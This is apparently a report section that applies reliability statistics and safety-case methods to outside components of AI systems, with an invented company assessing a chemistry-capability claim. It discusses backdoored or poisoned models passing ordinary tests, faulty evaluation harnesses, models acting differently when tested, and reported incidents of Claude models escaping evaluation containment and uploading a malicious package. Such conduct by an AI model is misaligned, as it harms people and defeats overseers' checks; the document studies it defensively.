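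AI developers could adopt this scheme with few changes. An error in an evaluation harness can hide a dangerous ability, so a developer that runs one harness and reads only the totals should rate that harness at level 3. If staff also read transcripts and rerun the test with independent software, the developer might justify level 2 or even level 1. A training library would probably stay at level 3, because nobody can tell from a finished checkpoint that the library introduced a small error. The scheme was designed for malfunctions, so developers would need separate safeguards against a model that can alter the harness during a test.

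### Why 1 in 10,000 takes 46,000 demands

The standards' rules for proof from use rest on a short calculation. A demand is an occasion on which a component has to perform its safety function, such as shutting down an overheating machine. Suppose the component fails on a fraction p of demands, and each demand is an independent draw with the same chance of failure. The chance of seeing no failures in n demands is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a failure rate below p with 99% confidence, that chance must be at most 1%:

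(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01

n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6/p

Showing with 99% confidence that a failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, which is 4.6 divided by the rate. At 95% confidence, the 4.6 becomes 3, and about 30,000 demands are enough.

IEC 61508 includes a table based on this calculation, which Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce. For equipment that runs continuously, it counts hours instead of demands. Each level covers a tenfold range of failure rates, and the table asks for enough failure-free use to support the lowest rate in that range. These are the figures for 99% confidence:

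| Level | Range of failures per demand | Demands needed | Range of dangerous failures per hour | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 460 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 4.6 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 4,600 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 46 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 46,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 460 million |
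| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 460,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 4.6 billion |

Daniels and Tudor's copy gives 460,000 hours for SIL 1, which must be a misprint because it breaks the pattern and the formula.

A million devices running day and night would accumulate 4.6 billion hours in about six months. Linux must have passed that total long ago, but its users run different versions, settings and hardware, and few record failures. Hours on a web server are also weak evidence of how reliably Linux would control a brake light.

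Daniels and Tudor add that the count has to start again after any failure. Statistically, a failure alone doesn't require this. If nobody changed the software, about 66,000 demands with one failure would support the same claim of 1 in 10,000. Fixing the fault creates a new version, however, so the count then has to start again.

Their more basic objection is that software doesn't fail at random. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run correctly for 35,040 hours, and fail the next day. The usual reply is that software fails predictably on a given input, but nobody knows when that input will arrive, so failures look random. Both points are sound. The calculation works when past demands are a fair sample of future ones. It doesn't work for the leap-year program because those four years of use did not include a 29 February.

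### Where a clean record runs out

Very low failure rates are out of reach even when the sample is fair. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. For that observer, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so the program has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. Civil aircraft systems often have to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion hours. Showing an even chance of lasting another billion hours would take a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

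Finding and fixing bugs brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, increasing testing nearly twelvefold lengthened the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

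A developer's good reputation gives only limited assurance about its next project. If a method has succeeded in all n past projects and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92%, far below the near-certainty an aircraft needs. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that it would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

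People often quote the paper as setting a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Looking back, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) denied this and said the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but then other doubts mattered more, such as whether the test software judges the answers correctly. AI evaluations have already run into that problem.

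### Proof from use for AI models

A popular chatbot probably answers 46,000 requests within minutes, so an AI developer could easily reach the number in the table. It would be harder to meet the conditions that make the number meaningful.

The record of past use starts again with each new version. Engineers can sometimes argue that a change to ordinary code leaves the earlier record valid, for example because it touches only a function that the product never calls. That argument is very hard to make for a new checkpoint of a model, because further training can change all of its parameters. A new chat template or a quantised copy also changes the system customers use. Even for vehicle software, Red Hat says that recertifying small changes by traditional methods takes significant effort, and it wants to make certification part of the update process.

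Past use also has to resemble the new use in content and length. Most chatbot requests have nothing to do with weapons, so a billion ordinary conversations may rarely test the safeguards against helping with weapons. Daniels and Tudor point out that running a million copies of a program for an hour each gives no confidence that one copy will run for two hours. Similarly, a million short chats provide little evidence about an agent that works unsupervised for a day.

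Then someone has to notice the failures. A crashed server is obvious, but a subtly wrong answer may go unreported. If users report only a fraction d of failures, a record with no reports supports a failure rate below 4.6/(nd), so the developer needs

n ≈ 4.6/(pd)

If users report one failure in ten, supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 requires 460,000 demands. The developer would also have to estimate the share of failures that users report, perhaps by having experts check a random sample of answers.

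The calculation does not work for planted faults, because it assumes that each demand is an independent draw with the same chance of failure, and an attacker chooses the demand. A model with a backdoor whose trigger never comes up in ordinary use would answer 46,000 ordinary requests, or 46 billion, exactly as a clean model would, but it would fail every time the attacker sent the trigger. A record of ordinary use therefore cannot distinguish the two models, and a test of this kind would not have caught the XZ backdoor either.

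### The case for containment

Engineers who cannot prove that a component is reliable enough can design the system to rely on it less. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions in separate, simple subsystems, which are easier to check. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to achieve it with separate safety mechanisms.

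Suppose a controller fails dangerously once in 1,000 demands, and a separate monitor misses one in 1,000 of those failures. If the misses are independent of what made the controller fail, harm follows once in a million demands. Testing that rate directly would take 4.6 million demands without a failure. Testing each part separately would take about 4,600 trials without a failure, although engineers would have to cause controller failures deliberately to test the monitor.

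The weak point is the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably in part because some inputs are hard for everyone. A later analysis of the same data found that a majority vote among three versions was still five to nine times as reliable as a single version.

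The barrier also has to be more trustworthy than the software it isolates. Red Hat's system lets entertainment software and safety functions share one kernel, and relies on features of Linux to keep them apart. The company therefore needs strong evidence about that kernel. The maker of an infusion pump whose screen runs on a separate processor would not need evidence that strong about the screen's software.

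Containment works well for many outside components in an AI system. A developer can run a downloaded library on a machine that stores no passwords and has no network access, and can limit what an agent may spend or delete, regardless of which model controls it. These limits can support a claim about what the system can do, even if the model has a backdoor.

A separate safety monitor works less well when the harm lies in the model's answer. An infusion pump's safety processor only has to compare a dose with a maximum, but recognising dangerous chemical advice requires knowledge of chemistry. In practice, the monitor is often another language model, which may share the first one's faults. The developer also can't remove unneeded parts of the model, as a carmaker does with Linux. The model may even have helped build the safeguards around it, given how much of Anthropic's code Claude now writes.

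## A worked safety case for outside components

A medical device maker has to specify what it needs from ready-made software and plan for the software's failure. Published work on safety cases for frontier AI has no equivalent step. It explains how to argue that a model is safe, and mostly takes the model's data, libraries and test software as given.

### What published safety cases leave out

Much of the later work builds on the outline in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). Its safety case has four parts: objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and a scope that states when the case holds. The sample scope describes a trillion-parameter model pretrained on text from Common Crawl, but the sample includes no claim about whether that text is free of planted documents. The sample evidence includes the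 evaluation script, which a reviewer could inspect, but there is no argument that the script works.

Buhl and colleagues define frontier developers as organisations that train complete systems, which excludes companies that build products on those systems. Cursor did most of the training for Composer 2 but started from Moonshot's checkpoint, so it doesn't fit clearly into either group.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) widens the safety argument from the model to the product, its users and its effects on society. It mentions the supply chain only under transparency, as something the developer should be open about. It recommends trusted sources in a table of data management methods, but doesn't explain how a developer would establish that a source can be trusted.

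In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise frontier safety cases for concentrating on release. They want evidence from the system's whole life, and their example divides the controls for each danger into those applied during development, at deployment and after deployment. The example has no category for components developed by others.

Anthropic has published the most detailed risk assessments of any laboratory cited here, but it does not present them as safety cases. It called its 2025 pilot a "risk report" because it was not arguing that it had achieved a level of risk set in advance. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists code backdoors and poisoned training data among the ways a catastrophe could begin. In both cases the concern is that Claude might plant them to help a future misaligned model, not that an outside supplier might introduce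 them.

Anthropic's August 2026 edition comes closer. It separates misalignment that emerges naturally from misalignment that someone engineers, and counts data poisoning as the second kind, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic rates the engineered kind as a low risk because a capable backdoor would be hard to insert unnoticed and few people would have a motive to insert one. This argument is about attackers in general and would be the same whichever datasets and libraries the company used.

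The security plans Anthropic published in October 2024 include measures for outside code, but the company did not connect those measures to any claim about what a model can do.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Small errors about what was tested can matter. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected it to state that red-teaming (simulated attack) had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system.

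### How one module relies on another

Safety engineers often split a long argument into modules, each with its own main claim and evidence. For example, a hospital's argument about a diagnostic model can rely on a separate module about the general-purpose model underneath it. Habli and colleagues draw their modular argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of showing claims, reasoning and evidence as linked boxes. They also mark the points where a reader needs a reason to be confident, and link each one to a further argument that the evidence is good enough.

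The link between two modules works like a contract. One module provides a claim and the conditions under which it holds, and the other may use the claim only if it meets those conditions. Suppose a module about an evaluation harness includes the claim that version 2.3 catches nine in ten dangerous answers, provided they are in English. A module about a model's abilities can use that figure for an English test but not for a French one. Red Hat's vehicle certificate likewise depends on its listed assumptions.

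Contracts make it easier to find what a change affects, but they can also hide circular reasoning. The module about the training data might rely on an output filter, while the module about the filter relies on clean data from the same crawl, so neither supports the other. A reviewer who reads one module at a time could miss this, so someone has to trace the links across the whole case.

Feakins and colleagues object more broadly to proposals for a separate "pretraining safety case", because the stages of a model's development affect one another and a case divided by stage can miss those effects. Clarke and colleagues' experiment supports this objection, since the German answers appeared only after training on the poisoned and clean lists together. A safety case with a separate module for each dataset would have led to a false conclusion, even if each module had correctly stated that its dataset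 passed a test.

Modules are still useful if their conditions are narrow enough. For example, a module can soundly claim that a dataset had no effect when developers trained a model on it alone. Extending that claim to a mixture containing the dataset requires testing the model trained on the mixture. Modular arguments therefore suit a serving library, whose effects an engineer can isolate, better than they suit a dataset or a checkpoint.

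### Petrel's claim about Wren

The companies, models and figures in the following example were invented for this report. A company called Petrel made an assistant called Wren by further training Juniper-30B, another company's open checkpoint, on a public web dataset. Petrel kept Juniper's tokenizer and chat template, used common open-source libraries for training and serving, and tested Wren with an open evaluation harness.

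Petrel claims that Wren cannot give a person without chemical training serious help in making a nerve agent. It counts advice as serious help if, in the judgement of expert chemists, it lets novices write a workable plan noticeably more often than a search engine does.

This is an inability argument, which Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use. It is more demanding than a claim about refusals because it must hold even when a user gets past Wren's refusals. Petrel therefore tests a copy of Wren that it has trained not to refuse, with long reasoning turned on. Inability arguments are becoming harder to make for the most capable models. In its February report, Anthropic still argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not provide serious help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but it relied on safeguards for known weapons.

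Petrel collects four kinds of evidence about each component: identity (that the file is the one Petrel examined), origin (where it came from), behaviour (what it does in tests) and containment (what limits the damage if it is faulty).

| Component | Identity | Origin | Behaviour | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper checkpoint | Hashes of the model files | Publisher's signed statement of lineage | Chemistry tests and backdoor scans of Juniper and Wren | Separate filter on Wren's answers |
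| Public web data | Hash of every document | Datasheet with sources and dates | Chemistry scores before and after training on the data | Same filter, if its own training data came from elsewhere |
| Tokenizer and template | Hashes, checked at every load | Comparison with Juniper's originals | A test of every vocabulary entry, and chemistry tests with respelled names | Read-only copies on the servers |
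| Training and serving libraries | Lock file with versions and hashes | Attestations, and a rebuild from public source | Comparison of answers from the tested and served copies | No secrets or outside network on the machines |
| Evaluation harness | Version, and hashes before and after each run | Signed release from the maintainers | Known-answer checks | Scoring on a machine that Wren cannot reach |

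Petrel then states what the argument needs from each component and decides how much credit the evidence earns.

| Component | Claim needed | Main defeater | Credit allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper checkpoint | Juniper brought no relevant skill that tests of Wren would miss | A skill that appears only with a trigger | Full for identity, partial for ordinary behaviour, very little against a trigger |
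| Public web data | Further training did not add such a skill | A few hundred planted documents | Partial for the bulk of the text, very little against planted documents |
| Tokenizer and template | Wren received the test questions as the chemists wrote them | A faulty token that garbles a chemical's name | Nearly full |
| Training and serving libraries | Customers get the model that Petrel tested | A genuine release that contains a bug or malicious code | High for serving, low for training |
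| Evaluation harness | If Wren had the skill, the tests would reveal it | Cut-off answers, lost reasoning or a bad scorer | Limited, and shared by every test |

The checkpoint's signed statement of lineage counts only as the publisher's word. The tests are stronger evidence, especially if Petrel also trains a copy on ordinary chemistry problems to try to draw out hidden knowledge. If a little extra training turns a clean result into a bad one, the checkpoint already had the skill and it was easy to bring out.

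Petrel might argue instead that anyone who wanted Juniper's chemistry capabilities could download Juniper. Anthropic's February report separates the risk that its own systems add from the risk there would be if every developer behaved in the same way. Petrel's argument is about added risk and may well be right, but it doesn't support the separate claim that Wren can't help.

Comparing chemistry scores before and after training gives the best evidence about the web data because it measures the data's effect on this model. A filter measures only what is in the text, and a random sample of any practical size would almost certainly miss a few hundred planted pages.

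The tokenizer gets nearly full credit because Petrel can read the files and test every entry. Its main defeater, which is easy to overlook in an inability argument, is that the name of a precursor chemical may be a faulty token. Wren may then answer nonsense in the test and appear to lack the knowledge, even though a customer who spells the name differently might get a correct answer. Petrel therefore repeats the chemistry tests with the names spelled in several ways.

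The libraries used for serving need separate treatment from those used for training. Petrel can compare the served model with the tested one by sending both the same few thousand prompts, so a serving fault that changes many answers would show up. It has no such comparison for training. This matters less for the present claim, because a bug in a training library affects customers only through the finished checkpoint, which Petrel tests. The same bug would do more to weaken a claim that Wren's safety training covered every case.

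To qualify the harness, Petrel needs a model that should fail the test. Training one to make nerve agents would be reckless, so Petrel could instead teach a copy of Wren a harmless skill of similar difficulty, such as planning the synthesis of a rare dye, and write a matching test. If the harness does not detect the dye skill, a clean result on nerve agents means very little.

Containment adds almost no support to the main claim, because a filter that blocks dangerous answers does not make Wren less knowledgeable. Containment does support a second claim, that a customer is unlikely to receive serious help even if Wren could give it. Petrel should state this second claim separately, so that a reader can see which claim is still supported if the tests turn out to be faulty.

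### One harness under every test

All Petrel's tests of Wren run on one harness, so a single fault in the harness could keep every test from detecting the skill. The effect is easy to calculate with invented numbers.

Before testing, Petrel thinks there is a 20% chance that Wren has the skill. If Wren has it and the harness works, each test has a 90% chance of finding it. There is a 10% chance that the harness has a fault that hides the skill completely. If Wren does not have the skill, every test is negative.

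If Wren has the skill, one test can still come back clean in two ways. The harness may hide the skill, which has a 10% chance, or the harness may work and the test may miss it, which has a chance of 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. Together that makes 19%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that Wren has the skill after one clean test is

0.2 × 0.19 / (0.2 × 0.19 + 0.8) ≈ 4.5%

After n clean tests on the same harness, the 0.19 becomes

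0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows, but the 0.1 for the harness stays. With a second, independent harness, both have to produce a false clean result, so the probability is 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.036.

| Clean results | Chance that Wren has the skill |
|---|---|
| None yet | 20% |
| One test | 4.5% |
| Two tests on the same harness | 2.7% |
| Three tests on the same harness | 2.5% |
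| Any number of tests on the same harness | Never below 2.4% |
| Two tests on two independent harnesses | 0.9% |

A second test on a different harness therefore adds more evidence than a thousand further tests on the old one. A safety case with two clean results from two harnesses would be stronger than one with twenty from a single harness, even though the longer list would look much more convincing.

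The calculation assumes that, when the harness works, one test's chance of missing the skill doesn't depend on whether another test missed it. Two tests that share most of their questions would break this assumption. The calculation also assumes that the two harnesses fail independently, which is unlikely if they use the same scoring model or copy the same faulty answer key. Suppose each harness still has a 10% chance of hiding the skill, but about half of that comes from a shared part with a 5% chance of a fault. Two clean results then leave 1.7%, about midway between the figures for one harness and for two independent ones.

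Petrel could also improve its existing harness. If known-answer checks reduced the chance of a hidden fault from 10% to 2%, two clean tests on that one harness would leave about 0.7%. That is slightly better than two unchecked harnesses, and may well be cheaper. But the 2% would be hard to justify, since the checks cover only the faults that somebody thought of.

A fault in outside test software has already affected a frontier laboratory. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the models reached the internet through a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment. According to Mowshowitz, the company noticed only after a retrospective review, and 141,006 evaluation runs had unintended internet access. The fault broke containment rather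 than hiding a model's skill, but it shows that a mistake in one outside component can affect a very large number of tests unnoticed.

Even a 0.9% chance may be too high if the harm is severe. The sample objective in Buhl and colleagues' outline is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million. If there is a 0.9% chance that Wren has the skill, Petrel would have to show that, if Wren does have it, the yearly chance of someone using it for such an attack is below about 1 in 90,000. Petrel would need evidence about attackers, materials and its own safeguards, which more tests of Wren could not provide.

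### Testing the whole system or tracing its parts

Petrel has put a lot of effort into establishing where its components came from. Some people would call most of this work unnecessary because Petrel can test the finished product. Feakins and colleagues find a similar view in much of the literature on frontier AI, where a system counts as safe to release because its developer tested it and found no problem.

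There is a good argument for relying on tests of Wren as a whole. Customers are harmed by what a system does, and a fault in a component matters only if it changes that. Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case must be about outcomes, and that showing a developer followed good practice is not enough. Testing Wren covers the combined effects of Juniper, the data and the libraries, including combinations that records of the separate parts would not reveal. Petrel also can't complete those records without help from Juniper's publisher, and the money it spends on tracing could pay for better tests.

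Tests cover only the inputs somebody tries, so a model with a backdoor can pass every test that lacks the trigger. For some artificial constructions, cryptographers have proved that no efficient test would find the backdoor. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted by NDTV, Anthropic expects backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect that safety cases will increasingly need evidence from inside the model or from its training. The evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour is mixed. In one of the July incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI while repeatedly stating that it believed it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still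 attacked. In that case, believing it was in a test does not seem to explain the behaviour.

People who put more weight on a component's history often compare AI with aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, rather than because test aircraft failed to crash. Manufacturers test aircraft, for example by checking how a bird strike affects an engine, but testing is one step among many. Cesarano and Monperrus go further and conclude that there is "no AI safety without AI supply chain integrity". Knowing a component's history also improves testing. If Petrel knows that one supplier's data used an unusual template, it can test how Wren responds to prompts in that template.

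The comparison with aircraft is limited, though, because an engineer can calculate from a wing's design how far it will bend, but nobody can work out from a list of datasets what a language model will be able to do. A model can gain a dangerous skill from components that nobody has tampered with and that all work as intended. For example, it can learn chemistry from ordinary chemistry papers. Even if Petrel had a complete history of every part of Wren and found no problems in it, it still would not know whether Wren could plan a synthesis.

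The kind of evidence that deserves more effort depends on the likely source of the danger. Suppose one percentage point of the 20% is the chance that Wren has the skill hidden behind a trigger no tester knows. With a perfect harness and unlimited tests, Petrel could rule out the other 19 points. The chance that Wren has the skill would still be 1 in 81, or about 1.2%, and more tests of the same kind would not lower it. Only evidence about origin or a search for triggers could lower it, though containment could limit the harm.

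One point is probably generous for Petrel's claim. An attacker has little reason to hide knowledge of nerve agents in another company's assistant, so most of the effort should go into testing. If Wren were a coding agent with access to customers' passwords, an attacker could gain a great deal from a trigger. A clean test result would then deserve much less weight until Petrel knew more about Juniper and had limited what the agent could access.

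### What should reopen the case

Petrel's argument covers particular files at a particular time. Habli and colleagues describe a safety case as evolving with the system. Buhl and colleagues suggest updating it at regular intervals or after events such as a new jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) or a significant improvement to the model. Their sample case allows for a year of better prompting and tools, and for extra training with up to 10% of the original compute. Beyond those limits, the developer has to write a new case. None of these triggers is a change in an outside component, so Petrel has to add its own.

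The work Petrel has to do after an update depends on which component changed. If the serving library changed, Petrel can repeat its comparison of the tested and served copies. If the harness has a new scorer, Petrel can apply it to saved transcripts. A new tokenizer or checkpoint creates a different model, so Petrel has to run the chemistry tests again. Petrel should decide which checks each kind of update requires before an update arrives, when nobody is waiting to release it.

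If a security advisory describes an accidental flaw in a library, Petrel checks whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in Wren. If the advisory identifies a release as malicious, Petrel has to find out which machines installed it, when they installed it, and what they could change. If one of them held the harness, Petrel can't rely on any test result since the installation until it has repeated the test on a clean machine. If one of them trained Wren, a matching hash for the finished checkpoint can't rule out tampering during training, because the hash was computed afterward.

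**A newly disclosed ancestor.** Suppose Juniper's publisher admits a year later that it distilled Juniper from another model, called Rowan. Three parts of the argument may change, even though no file on Petrel's servers has. The signed statement of lineage was false, so Petrel should stop giving credit to the publisher's other statements unless it can check them. If Petrel bought training data that a relative of Rowan generated, the data might have carried hidden traits into Wren. If both harnesses use scoring models that also descend from Rowan, they can no longer be treated as independent, and the 0.9% figure has to rise. With the degree of sharing assumed earlier, it would be 1.7%.

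A fault in test software can also change a laboratory's overall judgement. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Petrel also has to decide what to do with Wren while the case is open. Safety cases assume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, so a claim that has lost its support should not stand merely because nobody has disproved it. Petrel could withdraw Wren, restrict it to vetted customers, or temporarily rely on the separate claim about its output filter. The last option is available only if the filter does not depend on the component that failed.
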